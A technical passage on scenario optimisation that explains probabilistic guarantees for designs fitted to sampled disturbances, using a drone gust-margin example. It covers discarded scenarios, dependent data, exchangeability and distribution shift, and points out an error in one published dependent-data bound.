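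The theorem also applies to decisions that involve no optimisation. Campi and colleagues drew 1,000 symbols from an unknown alphabet and saw 11 different ones. They treated the list of symbols seen as the decision and obtained an upper bound of 7.69% on the probability that the next symbol would be new. A biologist who caught 1,000 insects from 11 species could make the same calculation if the catches were independent.

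A newer theorem, restated in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026), gives tighter bounds for most of these problems, again without requiring non-degeneracy. It uses the wait-and-judge equation with N in place of N + 1, the sum stopping at N − 1, and k now denoting the complexity. For the controller with three essential scenarios, it gives a bound of 2.5% instead of 3.9%. The theorem applies only if the order of the scenarios does not affect the design, adding scenarios that the design already satisfies leaves it unchanged, and adding one that it violates changes it. Exact optimisation with a fixed tie-break meets these conditions. If a local search can return a different design after the addition of a scenario that the current design satisfies, only the older bound applies.

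None of these counts can show that scenarios depend on one another. Copying every scenario ten times leaves the complexity unchanged, so the newer bound falls to about a tenth of its value.

### Discarding scenarios

A single freak gust can force a large margin. The engineer may want to drop it and accept a higher violation probability, but the bound has to account for the choice. For the drone's single margin, if the engineer discards the r largest gusts and uses the next one as the margin, then

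Pᴺ{V(x\*) > ε} ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, where i runs from 0 to r.

With r = 9, this is the 2008 sum for ten variables, so ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵ again require 2,942 gusts. The tenth largest of 2,942 gusts has the same guarantee as the largest of 1,146 but is a less conservative margin, because its violation probability averages 0.34% rather than 0.09%, closer to the permitted 1%. An engineer who deleted the nine largest gusts and applied the ordinary formula to the remaining 2,933 would report a β of about 10⁻¹³, which is too small by a factor of tens of millions.

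With d variables, the sum runs to r + d − 1. The original theorem also multiplied it by C(r + d − 1, r) and required the final design to violate every discarded scenario. For ten variables and 20 discarded scenarios, the factor is about ten million. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2022), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, proved that the factor is unnecessary if scenarios are discarded in a particular way. The engineer solves the program, removes its d support constraints, solves it again, and repeats this until r scenarios are gone. If a round has fewer than d support constraints, the engineer also removes other scenarios, in an order fixed beforehand, to bring the total to d. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, the example then needs about 5,900 scenarios instead of about 8,600.

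Romao and colleagues also show that their bound is exact for some problems, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. It requires non-degeneracy, and r must be a multiple of d. Some of the scenarios removed to reach that multiple may be harmless, and removing them does not improve performance. An engineer who wants to remove exactly one bad gust from a problem with ten variables must therefore use the older bound or one based on complexity.

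Garatti and Campi make discarding gradual by letting the design violate scenarios and adding ρ times the amount of each violation to the objective. A high ρ restores the original program, while lowering it improves performance but allows more violations. The violated scenarios influence the solution, so they count towards its complexity and raise the bound.

### Testing on fresh scenarios

An alternative to this theory is to test the finished design on M new scenarios. If V is above ε, the design passes all M with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴹ, as with the margin fixed in advance. The test scenarios must be i.i.d. draws from P and independent of the design, but the design itself can come from a non-convex problem, guesswork, or data that are not independent.

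However, a test that allows no failures is hard to pass. To match the 6.71% bound for the sphere at β = 10⁻⁶, the sphere would have to contain 199 fresh points in a row. Its true violation probability is 3.67%, so this would happen about once in 1,700 attempts. The engineer can instead plan a test that allows some failures. If a design fails at most r times in M tests, the relevant probability is the sum given above for a single margin with r discarded gusts, with M in place of N. The same sum applies to failures recorded while monitoring a design in use.

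Even so, fresh data may do little to improve the bound. About 37 of 1,000 new points would fall outside the sphere, and 37 failures give a bound of 7.3%. Counting the 28 support constraints gave 6.71% with no extra points. When scenarios are hard to obtain and the program meets the conditions of the theory, using them all in the design makes more sense. A fresh test is more useful when those conditions are doubtful.

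The test's confidence level also no longer holds if the team reuses the same scenarios to choose a design. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, 459 test scenarios are enough. Suppose a team tries 50 designs on the same 459 scenarios and adopts one that passes, but every design has a V just above 1% and the designs fail on unrelated disturbances. Each design passes with a probability of about 1%, but the probability that at least one passes is 39%.

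A union bound corrects this. If the team may try K designs, the probability that any bad one passes is at most K(1 − ε)ᴹ, so the team needs

M ≥ ln(K/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

Checking 50 designs requires 848 scenarios instead of 459. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of designs, K, but the team must fix K beforehand and count every design it tries.

The correction works for a fixed list of designs. It also works if the team redesigns after each failure, provided it learns only that the design failed. The design that follows each failure is then settled before the test begins, so there are still only K possible designs. This stops being true once the team looks at which scenarios failed.

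Suppose the drone team starts with ten small margins, runs 1,146 test gusts, and raises each margin just enough to cover the gusts that exceeded it. Each margin is now the largest test gust in its direction, so the team has solved the scenario program on its test set. The new design passes the same test, but the formula for a test without failures doesn't apply, because the test gusts determined the design. The formula would put the probability that V exceeds 1% at β = 10⁻⁵, but if ten different gusts set the ten margins, that probability is about 29%. At β = 10⁻⁵ the team can claim only that V is at most 2.6%, the bound the 2008 theorem gives for ten variables.

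### Requirements added later

Sometimes the requirements change after the design is finished. Carè and colleagues show how to certify a further requirement using the same scenarios as the design. The engineer counts the scenarios for which the design fails the new requirement, adds them to the scenarios that determine the design, and computes the bound from the total.

Their example is a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft with seven uncertain parameters, designed from 2,000 scenarios with β = 10⁻⁷. Four scenarios determined the controller, so the probability that a new aircraft would violate the design constraint, which also keeps a running cost below 12.04, was at most 1.53%. They then bounded the probability that the cost would exceed 80% of that figure. A stricter constraint, which guarantees the lower cost, failed for 71 of the scenarios. Adding the four that determined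 the controller gives 75, and the resulting bound is 6.94%.

The method works because it treats the count of failures as part of the decision. A new scenario that fails the stricter requirement changes the count, just as one that violates the original requirement changes the design, so the theorem for consistent procedures applies to the design and count together. The stricter requirement may depend on the scenarios only through the finished design. An engineer who tries several thresholds and reports the most favorable one needs a union bound here too.

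When a design has several requirements from the start, the engineer could compute a separate bound for each and divide β among them. This gives a box of possible values for the violation probabilities, with one corner where all of them are at their upper limits. Garatti, Manieri and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making*, prove that a smaller region is enough. They count the support constraints for each requirement and use all the counts at once, which excludes that corner. Each requirement can have its own data set, for example when several companies make a decision together without sharing their records. The theorem requires non-degeneracy and scenarios that are i.i.d. within and across the data sets. Companies working at different sites may find the i.i.d. assumption hard to justify.

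### Conditioning on the observed complexity

The β in the wait-and-judge theorem limits how often V exceeds the computed bound across all samples, but not how often this happens among the samples that produce exactly one support constraint. An engineer who sees one support constraint and computes a bound of 1.49% therefore cannot use the theorem to say that, given this count, V is almost certainly below 1.49%.

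Garatti and Campi (2023), in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, proved that no useful statement of that kind is possible without further information. In their counterexample, the problem is to find the lowest point in a plane that satisfies every sampled constraint. With probability q a constraint is U-shaped and requires the point to lie inside the U. Otherwise it is V-shaped, and every V lies above all the U's. The solution has a single support constraint only if at most one of the N constraints is V-shaped, and in that case it violates practically all the V's. So whenever there is only one support constraint, the violation probability is at least 1 − q, and q can be arbitrarily small.

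This does not contradict the wait-and-judge theorem, because such samples are rare. With q = 0.1 and N = 20, a count of one has a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. The theorem guarantees that a low count and a high V rarely occur together. When they do, it may be because the low count is itself rare.

To rule this out, the engineer needs some idea of how likely the observed count was. Garatti and Campi express this as a prior, in the Bayesian sense, but only on the distribution of the complexity. A prior on P itself would be far harder to specify. Let p be the unknown probability of seeing the count h, and let b be an upper limit, valid for every P, on the probability that the count is h and V exceeds ε. Then

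Pr(V > ε given count h) ≤ E[min(p, b)] / E[p],

where E is the average over the prior. If the prior does not concentrate on tiny values of p, the result is close to b/E[p], which is small.

With 2,500 scenarios, ten variables and a uniform prior, observing ten support constraints gives a probability of at least 99.77% that V is below ε = 1%. With 1,000 variables, the same observation gives only 6%, because a uniform prior over 1,001 possible counts makes each count unlikely. Raising ε to 1.5% increases the figure to 99.86%. The result depends little on the prior. In the example with U's and V's, a prior probability of one in ten million that all constraints are U-shaped gives almost the same result as certainty, because a count of one is much rarer when they are not all U-shaped.

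They tested the method on an archive of 68,040 images, each described by 25 numbers. They drew 500 images, found the smallest box that contained them, and counted 13 support constraints. With a uniform prior, they could strongly believe that fewer than 7% of images fall outside the box. They then repeated the draw 10,000 times, and the repetitions with 13 support constraints agreed with this result. They had shuffled the archive before drawing to remove any order in it, which made the draws representative of the archive. The test therefore confirms the result for other images in the same archive, but it can't show whether next year's images will resemble them.

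Calafiore's 2026 paper identifies exactly what information the count lacks. Let pₙ(k) be the probability that a sample of n scenarios has complexity k. For i.i.d. scenarios and rules whose decisive scenarios stay the same when irrelevant ones are removed, he proves that, given complexity k, the average of (1 − V)ᴹ is

(p_{N+M}(k) / p_N(k)) · C(N, k) / C(N + M, k).

If the probability of complexity k does not change as the sample grows, the first ratio is 1 and V follows the Beta distribution of the 2008 theorem with k in place of d, a substitution that fails in general. In the example with U's and V's, however, the probability of a count of one falls by a factor of almost ten with each added scenario. For q = 0.1 and N = 20, the formula correctly gives an average V of 0.90. An engineer with a simulator can estimate these probabilities by drawing many samples of different sizes. An engineer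 with a single record has observed the complexity only once and must derive the probabilities from the structure of the problem or assume them.

### Constraint scaling

All these bounds hold for any P, and they need at least about 1/ε scenarios. An engineer who assumes something about the tail of P can use fewer scenarios by imposing a stricter constraint. For the drone, this means multiplying the largest gust in a short record by a factor s.

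Suppose gusts follow an exponential distribution with an unknown mean μ. A new gust exceeds a margin x with probability e^(−x/μ), so doubling the margin squares this probability. With s = 2, V is therefore at most 1% if the largest sampled gust has a violation probability of at most 10%. Ensuring this with β = 10⁻⁵ takes 110 gusts instead of 1,146. The engineer must know that the tail is exponential but does not need to know μ.

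Using fewer gusts in this way reduces performance. If the mean is 10 centimetres, twice the largest of 110 gusts averages 106 centimetres, while the largest of 1,146 averages 76. The guarantee also depends on the assumed tail. If the probability of exceeding x falls only as 1/x², doubling the margin divides that probability by four, and the guaranteed bound from the same 110 gusts is 2.5% instead of 1%. A record of 110 gusts contains on average about one from the strongest 1%, which is hardly enough to distinguish the two tails. The 110 gusts must still be independent, because the 10% comes from the same product of probabilities as before.

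## What happens when the scenarios depend on one another

### 1,146 readings from 20 days

The drone's margin needs 1,146 independent gusts for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵. A wind sensor can record that many readings in an afternoon, so the requirement looks easy to meet. Suppose the engineer collects the readings on 20 widely separated days, about 57 a day, and the wind is so steady that all the readings from one day show the same gust. The days are independent and every reading has the distribution P. But the largest of the 1,146 readings is simply the largest of 20 independent gusts, so

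Pr{V(x\*) > 0.01} = 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The engineer treats the readings as independent and reports that the probability of V exceeding 1% is at most one in 100,000. It is actually 82%, because the data contain only 20 independent gusts, one per day. The violation probability V averages 1/21, or 4.8%, instead of 0.09%. At β = 10⁻⁵, the engineer can claim only that V is at most 44%. Taking more readings per day does not help, because readings from the same day share a gust. Supporting the 1% bound requires 1,146 days of data, or more than three years of daily flights.

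A useful summary is the effective number of scenarios, meaning the number of independent scenarios that would give the same probability of a bad design. Here it is 20. Most records lie somewhere between this case and full independence. Suppose each reading repeats the previous one with probability ρ and is otherwise a new, independent draw from P. The margin is too small only if the first gust is below the strength g that a new gust exceeds with probability ε, and every later reading is either a repeat or a new gust below g. This gives

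Pr{V(x\*) > ε} = (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ρ)ε)ᴺ⁻¹.

With ρ = 0.9, the probability for 1,146 readings is 31%, the same as for 115 independent gusts.

The effective number depends on whether the strongest gusts come in clusters, because those gusts determine the margin. The correlation between readings does not determine it. In the record just described, neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose instead that a record is made of blocks of ten readings. With probability 1%, a block is a storm, and its readings are independent draws from the strongest 1% of gusts. Otherwise they are independent draws from the other 99%. Each reading still has the distribution P, and if P is exponential, two readings in the same block have a correlation of only 0.21. But the probability that none of the 115 blocks is a storm is 0.99¹¹⁵, which is again 31%.

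Dependence can also help. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* gives the example of a process that repeats a fixed cycle of states. If the gusts cycle through 100 different values in a fixed order from a random starting point, any 100 consecutive readings include the largest, so V is zero. A sample of 100 independent draws from the same values would miss the largest 37% of the time. An engineer who knows only that the scenarios are dependent therefore can't tell whether the i.i.d. bound is too optimistic or too cautious.

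### Keeping every a-th reading

Today's wind carries little information about the wind a month from now. When dependence weakens over time like this, the engineer can compute the design from only every a-th reading and add a term to the bound for the dependence that remains.

That term requires a measure of dependence. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The mixing coefficient κ(a) is the total variation distance between P and the distribution of the reading a steps ahead given everything recorded so far, averaged over all possible pasts. If this average varies over time, κ(a) is its largest value. κ(a) is zero for independent readings from P, and is a version of the β-mixing coefficient, whose β is unrelated to the confidence parameter. *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Optimization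 with Dependent Data* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter coefficient, which takes the largest distance over all possible pasts instead of the average.

Suppose the engineer keeps M readings, each a steps after the one before. Replace the last of them with an independent draw from P. By the definition of κ(a), this changes the probability of any event by at most κ(a). Then replace the second-to-last, and so on. After M − 1 replacements all the readings are independent, and no event's probability has changed by more than (M − 1)κ(a) in total. "The sample produces a design with V above ε" is one such event, so for a convex program with d variables

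Pr{V(x\*) > ε} ≤ Σ C(M, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴹ⁻ⁱ + (M − 1)κ(a), where i runs from 0 to d − 1.

The sum is the 2008 bound for M scenarios. Learning theory uses the same kind of correction. *Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β-mixing samples* (Barrera and Gobet, 2021) extends bounds for independent data to dependent data by adding an error term that depends on the mixing coefficients.

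In the record with repeats, the reading *a* steps ahead is still the current gust with probability ρᵃ and is otherwise a fresh draw, so κ(*a*) = ρᵃ when P is continuous. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and β = 10⁻⁵ is divided equally between the two terms. For ε = 0.01, the first term requires 1,215 kept readings and the second then requires a spacing of 184, so the whole record must contain 223,377 readings.

The exact formula for this record shows that 11,499 consecutive readings would have been enough, so the repair requires 19 times as many readings as necessary. It requires so many because it treats any remaining dependence as if it did the worst possible damage. If the only design variable is a single margin, the engineer can still use the largest gust in the whole record, since a larger margin is never less safe. With more variables, adding the skipped readings to the program could change the design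 in ways that the bound doesn't cover.

A bigger difficulty is knowing κ. In this example, κ(184) must be about 4 × 10⁻⁹. For β = 10⁻¹⁰, the spacing would be 299 and κ would have to be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. An error of only 0.001 in the estimate of κ changes the bound by 1.2 when M is 1,215, which makes the bound useless. The engineer must therefore extrapolate from a model of how the dependence fades, although the main attraction of the scenario approach was that it avoided a model.

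*Generalization for slowly mixing processes* notes that even for Markov chains with finitely many states, the data needed to estimate the mixing time grow with the mixing time itself. For continuous states, it says, "we are limited to educated guesses". Shalizi's notebook *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009, updated 2026) gives somewhat more reason for hope. It originally said that nobody really knew how to estimate mixing rates, but a later note points to a histogram-based method that Shalizi developed with Daniel McDonald and Mark Schervish. Such estimates can show that dependence fades quickly, but they are far from accurate to a few parts in a billion.

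Data points taken from a single simulated trajectory have the same problem as the sensor record. An engineer can avoid it by restarting the simulator for every scenario. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which each run continues until its state has nearly the right distribution, and the engineer keeps only the final state. They point out that this wastes most of the simulated data and is impossible when only one trajectory exists.

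### A claim that dependence makes no difference

Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, objects to mixing bounds for much the same reasons: they reduce the effective sample size, the coefficients are usually unknown, and the extra term rules out the very small β that users of scenario programs want. Lauer's alternative is a theorem with no such term, under which sample sizes from statistical learning theory apply unchanged to dependent scenarios.

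The theorem uses the VC-dimension, D. This is the largest number of disturbances for which the available designs can produce every possible pattern of met and violated requirements. For the single margin D = 1, because no margin can fail on the weaker of two gusts and hold for the stronger one. The theorem covers any stationary sequence of scenarios, meaning one whose joint distribution stays the same when shifted in time, provided that the program always has a solution. It states that V is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, once

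N ≥ (5/ε)(D ln(40/ε) + ln(4/β)).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, the margin requires 10,597 gusts. If the gusts are independent, this number is sufficient but far more than necessary, since 1,146 are enough.

But 10,597 copies of a single gust are also a stationary sequence. V then exceeds 1% with probability 99%. Under the theorem, that probability should be at most 0.001%, so the theorem is false as stated. The bound can also fail when the dependence fades over time. If each reading repeats the previous one with probability 0.999, 10,597 readings still give a margin with V above 1% in 89% of cases.

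The error is in a step called symmetrisation. The proof pairs each scenario with a "ghost" scenario drawn independently from the same distribution. For a fixed design, let Dᵢ be 1 if the design fails on ghost i but not on scenario i, −1 if it fails on scenario i but not on ghost i, and 0 otherwise. Each Dᵢ is symmetric, meaning that 1 and −1 are equally likely. In the proof, this is taken to mean that multiplying every Dᵢ by its own random sign leaves the distribution of their average unchanged. The proof then applies an inequality for independent variables to the randomly signed terms.

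The conclusion requires the differences to be jointly symmetric, so that flipping the sign of any one leaves the distribution of the whole list unchanged. With two copies of one gust and a margin that fails half the time, neither difference can be 1 if the gust exceeds the margin, and neither can be −1 if it does not. So D₁ = 1 and D₂ = −1 never occur together. Independent random signs add independence that the data lack, and with them this pair of values occurs with probability 1/16. For a long list of copies, the average of the differences is close to 0.5 or −0.5, whereas the average with random signs is close to zero.

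Lauer uses the same step to derive a second sample size, for designs that satisfy every scenario with a margin. The counterexample with copies of a single gust contradicts that result too. Lauer does not claim to extend the Campi–Garatti theorem, and notes that the theorem's proof relies heavily on independence. The open archive HAL lists no correction to the March 2023 preprint, and nobody appears to have published a reply.

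A weaker guarantee holds for ergodic processes, in which long-run frequencies within a single record match the probabilities under P. Shalizi's notebook cites a result by Terrence Adams and Andrew Nobel that, if the VC-dimension is finite, the observed failure rates of all designs converge uniformly to their true violation probabilities, though the convergence may be arbitrarily slow. A long enough record is therefore sufficient, but nobody can say how long without knowing more about the dependence.

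### The next disturbance

For fully supported problems, Calafiore's proof that the average violation probability is d/(N + 1) requires only that the scenarios be exchangeable. Exchangeable scenarios can be dependent, as N copies of one draw are, so this guarantee holds under some forms of dependence.

For other convex programs that always have a solution, the probability that the next disturbance violates the design computed from the N recorded ones is at most d/(N + 1). If the next disturbance violates that design, it must be a support constraint of the program solved with all N + 1 disturbances, which has at most d support constraints. Under exchangeability, each of the N + 1 disturbances is equally likely to be one of them.

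Conformal prediction uses the same reasoning to construct a set that will contain the next observation with a chosen probability. The user picks a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual an observation is compared with the others, and the set contains every value whose score would not rank among the highest. If the observations are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to have any rank, ties aside. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the method's guarantee requires only exchangeability, which i.i.d. data satisfy.

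In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos derive the scenario bound from the conformal one. They solve the program with all N + 1 disturbances and score each one by f(x\*, δᵢ), the value of its constraint at the solution. In a fully supported problem, the d support constraints hold with equality, so their disturbances have the highest scores. A new disturbance violates the original design exactly when it is one of those d. The set of disturbances that the design can handle is therefore a conformal prediction set with an error probability of d/(N + 1). In the gust problem, this set contains every gust up to the largest one recorded.

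Their proof assumes independence for simplicity, although they mention that exchangeability is enough for some of the results. In *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026) state that the bound on the average violation probability requires exchangeable data and the high-confidence bound requires i.i.d. data. They also apply the first bound after discarding scenarios in rounds of d. With ten variables and two rounds, for example, the bound is 30/(N + 1), so 2,999 exchangeable scenarios keep the average violation probability at or below 1%.

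Both statements are about the next disturbance in the same sequence, which need not be a fresh draw from P. If the record consists of copies of one gust and the next reading is another copy, that reading never exceeds the margin and the bound of 1/(N + 1) holds trivially, but a fresh draw from P would exceed the margin half the time on average.

For the same reason, shuffling does not fix the 20-day record. It makes the 1,146 readings exchangeable with each other, but not with a reading from day 21. Day 21's gust is exchangeable only with the 20 daily gusts, and exceeds the margin with probability 1/21.

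The average is also less sensitive to dependence that fades. If the engineer keeps M readings spaced a steps apart, and the next disturbance comes at least a steps after the last one, an argument that replaces the readings one at a time bounds the violation probability by d/(M + 1) + Mκ(a). *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) gives guarantees of the same form, with a small extra error added to the usual one. For the record with ρ = 0.9, keeping 199 readings at a spacing of 101 brings the bound below 1%. This requires about 20,000 readings instead of 223,377, and κ has to be about 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 4 × 10⁻⁹. However, the engineer can no longer be almost certain that this particular margin is a good one.

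### One hidden regime

For exchangeable scenarios, part of the high-confidence bound can be recovered. By de Finetti's theorem, every exchangeable distribution over infinite sequences is a mixture of i.i.d. ones (Vovk, 2025, *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*). An infinite exchangeable sequence therefore behaves as if someone first drew a distribution R at random and then drew every value independently from R. R is a hidden regime that stays the same for the whole sequence.

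The sequence must be able to continue indefinitely. Suppose an operator schedules one flight on a calm day and one on a windy day, in random order. The two flights are exchangeable, but if the first is calm, the second must be windy, which independent draws from a hidden regime cannot guarantee. Vovk stresses that the difference between exchangeable and i.i.d. data matters for finite sequences.

Once R is fixed, the scenarios are i.i.d. draws from R. The Campi–Garatti theorem holds for every distribution, so it holds for R, whichever regime that turns out to be. Averaging over the possible regimes gives

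Pr{V_R(x\*) > ε} ≤ β,

where V_R is the violation probability under the current regime and β is the usual bound. The engineer does not need to know how many regimes exist or which one applies.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the distribution of the success rate over future observations for exchangeable data, both for a finite batch and in the limit. A simple ranking argument gives the same kind of result in the gust problem. With N = 1,146, at least 11 of the next 1,000 gusts exceed the margin only if the 11 strongest of all 2,146 gusts are among those 1,000. Ignoring ties, the probability of this is 0.02%. It is larger than 10⁻⁵ because the failure rate in 1,000 flights fluctuates around V_R. As the batch grows, the probability that more than 1% of its gusts exceed the margin approaches 10⁻⁵.

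The bound fails for the overall distribution P, which mixes the regimes. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether a site is permanently calm or permanently windy. Gusts are exponential with a mean of 10 centimetres at a calm site and 20 at a windy one. The engineer records 1,146 gusts. At either kind of site, V_R exceeds 1% with probability 10⁻⁵. But the violation probability under P is the average of the values for the two regimes, and it exceeds 1% with probability 32%. When it does, the reason is nearly always that the site is calm and the margin is too small for a windy one.

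Learning theorists found the same distinction. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning gives guarantees with an error level and a confidence level, like ε and β. Pestov (2010), in *Predictive PAC learnability*, notes that no nontrivial class of concepts is learnable in the ordinary sense under general exchangeable data, and shows that learning becomes possible again when success means predicting future points of the same sequence. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, extend the idea to mixtures of ergodic processes, where only the component in which the learner is "stuck" matters.

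Pestov's version needs slightly more data, because the regime can't be fully identified from the record. For the margin, let p be the probability, given the record, that V_R exceeds ε. The average of p over all records is at most β, so p exceeds √β for at most a fraction √β of records. For all other records, the next gust exceeds the margin with probability at most ε + √β. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, this bound is 1.32%, and it holds for all but at most 0.32% of records. Reducing β to 10⁻¹⁰, which takes 2,292 gusts, lowers √β to a negligible 0.001%.

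These results hold only if the regime stays the same after the record ends. If another coin toss decides the next season's regime, the recorded and future gusts are no longer exchangeable. A margin based on 1,146 calm gusts fails on 2.6% of windy flights on average, and its violation probability under the windy regime exceeds 1% in 89% of cases. A calm record is followed by a windy season with probability one in four, so the engineer's claim about the next season is wrong 22% of the time. Collecting more calm gusts helps a little by raising the margin, but no number of them extends the guarantee to the windy season.

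If a new toss decides the regime every year, the years are the independent units. A record of k years contains no windy year with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so it takes 17 years for this probability to fall below 10⁻⁵. The 20-day record is an extreme case of the same problem, with a new regime every day and only one gust strength in each.

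## What happens when future disturbances follow another distribution

Suppose every gust in the record is an independent draw from P. The guarantee then holds for P. But the drone will fly next year, perhaps in another season or for another operator, and its gusts will follow the future distribution Q. The engineer therefore cares about V_Q(x\*), the probability under Q that a new gust violates the design. The theorem does not bound this probability, and to bound it the engineer has to assume something about how far Q can be from P.

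### Rare events and impossible events

Suppose that one flight in 10,000 meets a thunderstorm gust, and that any design fitted without such a gust fails when one strikes. An engineer who collects 2,942 gusts to set ten margins has a 75% chance of recording no thunderstorm gust, since 0.9999²⁹⁴² is about 0.75. The guarantee accounts for this because V includes every gust that makes the design fail, whether or not the sample contained a similar one. Thunderstorm gusts add at most 0.01% to V, a hundredth of the permitted 1%.

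Suppose instead that the operator grounds the drone whenever a thunderstorm is near. Storm gusts then have probability zero under P, so the record will never contain one. The guarantee is still correct, but it doesn't cover flights in storms. If a new operator drops the rule, the design may fail on any fraction of those flights.

A record of 2,942 flights without a storm gust could mean that storms are rare or that the operator grounds its aircraft during storms, so the engineer has to know how the operator chose the flights. More data would help only if storms are rare, in which case about 115,000 flights would include at least one storm gust with probability 1 − 10⁻⁵. Under the grounding rule, no number of flights would include one.

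Rare events can also cause failures if they become common. If storm gusts start hitting one flight in 20, a design fitted to scenarios that included no storm gusts fails on at least 5% of flights.

### Likelihood ratios and total variation

One way to limit the damage is to assume that no event has more than M times its probability under P:

Q(E) ≤ M · P(E) for every event E.

The gusts that violate x\* make up one such event, so V_Q(x\*) ≤ M · V(x\*). This bound holds even though the sample determines the event, because the inequality covers all events at once. To keep V_Q below ε, the engineer plans the study for a violation level of ε/M. For the drone's single margin, with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, M = 2 raises the required number of gusts from 1,146 to 2,297. In a convex program with d variables, the average of V_Q is at most M · d/(N + 1).

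The engineer can also assume that no event's probability changes by more than t, the total variation distance between P and Q. Then V_Q(x\*) ≤ V(x\*) + t, so the engineer plans for ε − t instead of ε. With t = 0.005 and ε = 0.01, this again requires 2,297 gusts.

The two assumptions lead to different sample requirements when ε is small. For ε = 0.001, 23,021 gusts are enough if M = 2, but no number is enough if t = 0.005, because the correction alone exceeds the permitted level.

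A bound on the total variation distance between P and Q cannot, by itself, certify a violation level below that bound, however good the proof. Suppose storms are impossible under P, and Q produces a storm gust with probability 0.005 and otherwise draws from P. The total variation distance is 0.005, and every margin too small for a storm has a V_Q of at least 0.005, even if the engineer knows P perfectly. No finite M bounds the probability of every event under Q by M times its probability under P, because a storm has probability zero under P. Using a finite M therefore requires assuming that whatever is impossible under P is also impossible under Q, and this assumption is what allows it to certify very small violation levels.

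The distribution can change a lot by other measures even when M is finite. If half of the recorded flights took place in the afternoon and all future flights will, every event has at most twice its old probability, so M is 2. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is then 0.5.

### Adjusted violation levels for 25 normal distributions

Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, compared these two measures of distance with three others. They start from an ambiguity set, a set of distributions near P, and require the guarantee to hold for all of them. For each measure, they ask how small an event's probability under P must be to keep its probability below ε under every distribution in the set. For the likelihood ratio, this threshold is ε/M.

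Their test case is a collection of 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each measure, they chose the normal distribution P that gave the smallest ambiguity set containing all 25, then computed the adjusted level for ε = 0.01.

| Measure of distance | Standard deviation of the chosen P | Size of the ambiguity set | Adjusted level for ε = 0.01 |
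|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio (M) | 2.03 | 2.05 | 0.0049 |
| Chi-square | 1.75 | 0.36 | 0.0003 |
| Total variation (t) | 1.59 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Hellinger | 1.48 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1.59 | 0.19 | 0 |

An adjusted level of 0 means that the method permits no violations under P, so no finite sample is enough. Total variation gives a level of 0 because 0.24 is far larger than 0.01. For the single margin, a level of 0.0049 requires about 2,340 scenarios and a level of 0.0003 requires about 38,400.

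The chi-square distance, c, is the average under P of the squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns it into the bound

V_Q ≤ V + √(cV).

When V is small, the square root dominates, so the permitted V is roughly ε²/c. Reducing ε by a factor of ten then requires about a hundred times as many scenarios, compared with ten times as many for the likelihood ratio. Heinlein and colleagues find that the likelihood ratio gives the best adjusted level in their example for every ε below 0.4.

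That result depends on the choice of P. The likelihood ratio is bounded only if P has the longest tail of all the distributions, which is why the chosen P has a larger standard deviation than any of the 25. The value M = 2.05 also holds only for those 25. Under the same P, a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, at the corner of the stated range, has an M of about 20. A slightly wider P, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.145, covers the whole range with an M of about 2.5.

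They also tried the correction on model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. Their controller planned two steps ahead for a system with two state variables, using 1,000 disturbances sampled uniformly from a square. In the test, the disturbances came only from the four corners of the square, where their density was four times as high, so M was 4. They computed 800 control plans from fresh samples and ran each on 40,000 trajectories. The distribution of violation probabilities was close to what the theory predicts, and the corrected bound was slightly conservative.

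However, M = 4 applies to the disturbance at a single step, and likelihood ratios multiply across independent steps. If the disturbances at the two steps are independent, M for the pair is 16, so the theorem with M = 4 does not cover a requirement that depends on both, although the bound still held in the simulation. Over 300 independent steps, M would be 4³⁰⁰, and no sample could be large enough to compensate. The drone example avoids this problem because each scenario is one number, the strongest gust of a flight.

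### Where M would come from

In both examples, Heinlein and colleagues computed M from distributions they had chosen themselves. An engineer with recorded gusts knows neither P nor Q, and cannot easily estimate M from data at the new site. The ratio matters most for the event that the design fails. Showing that this event has probability at most 2 × 0.005 under Q means showing directly that V_Q is at most 1%, and an engineer with enough data from Q to do that no longer needs P.

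With a simulator, the engineer chooses P and can give it a long tail. If P is exponential with a mean of 20 centimetres, then M = 2 works for every exponential distribution with a mean between 10 and 20 centimetres. But the engineer must still believe that the real gusts follow one of those distributions.

How the engineer collected the record can also determine M. Suppose each recorded flight took place in a randomly chosen season, with probability 1/4 for each, and the drone will in future fly only in winter. P is then an equal mixture of four seasonal distributions and Q is the winter one, so Q(E) ≤ 4 · P(E) for every event E. M is therefore 4, and the single margin needs 4,600 gusts. The engineer could instead keep only the winter flights, and would need 1,146 of them, or about 4,584 flights in all. The two totals are nearly the same, but the margin based on M = 4 is valid for any future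 mix of the four seasons. In general, M is the largest factor by which any season's share of flights can grow.

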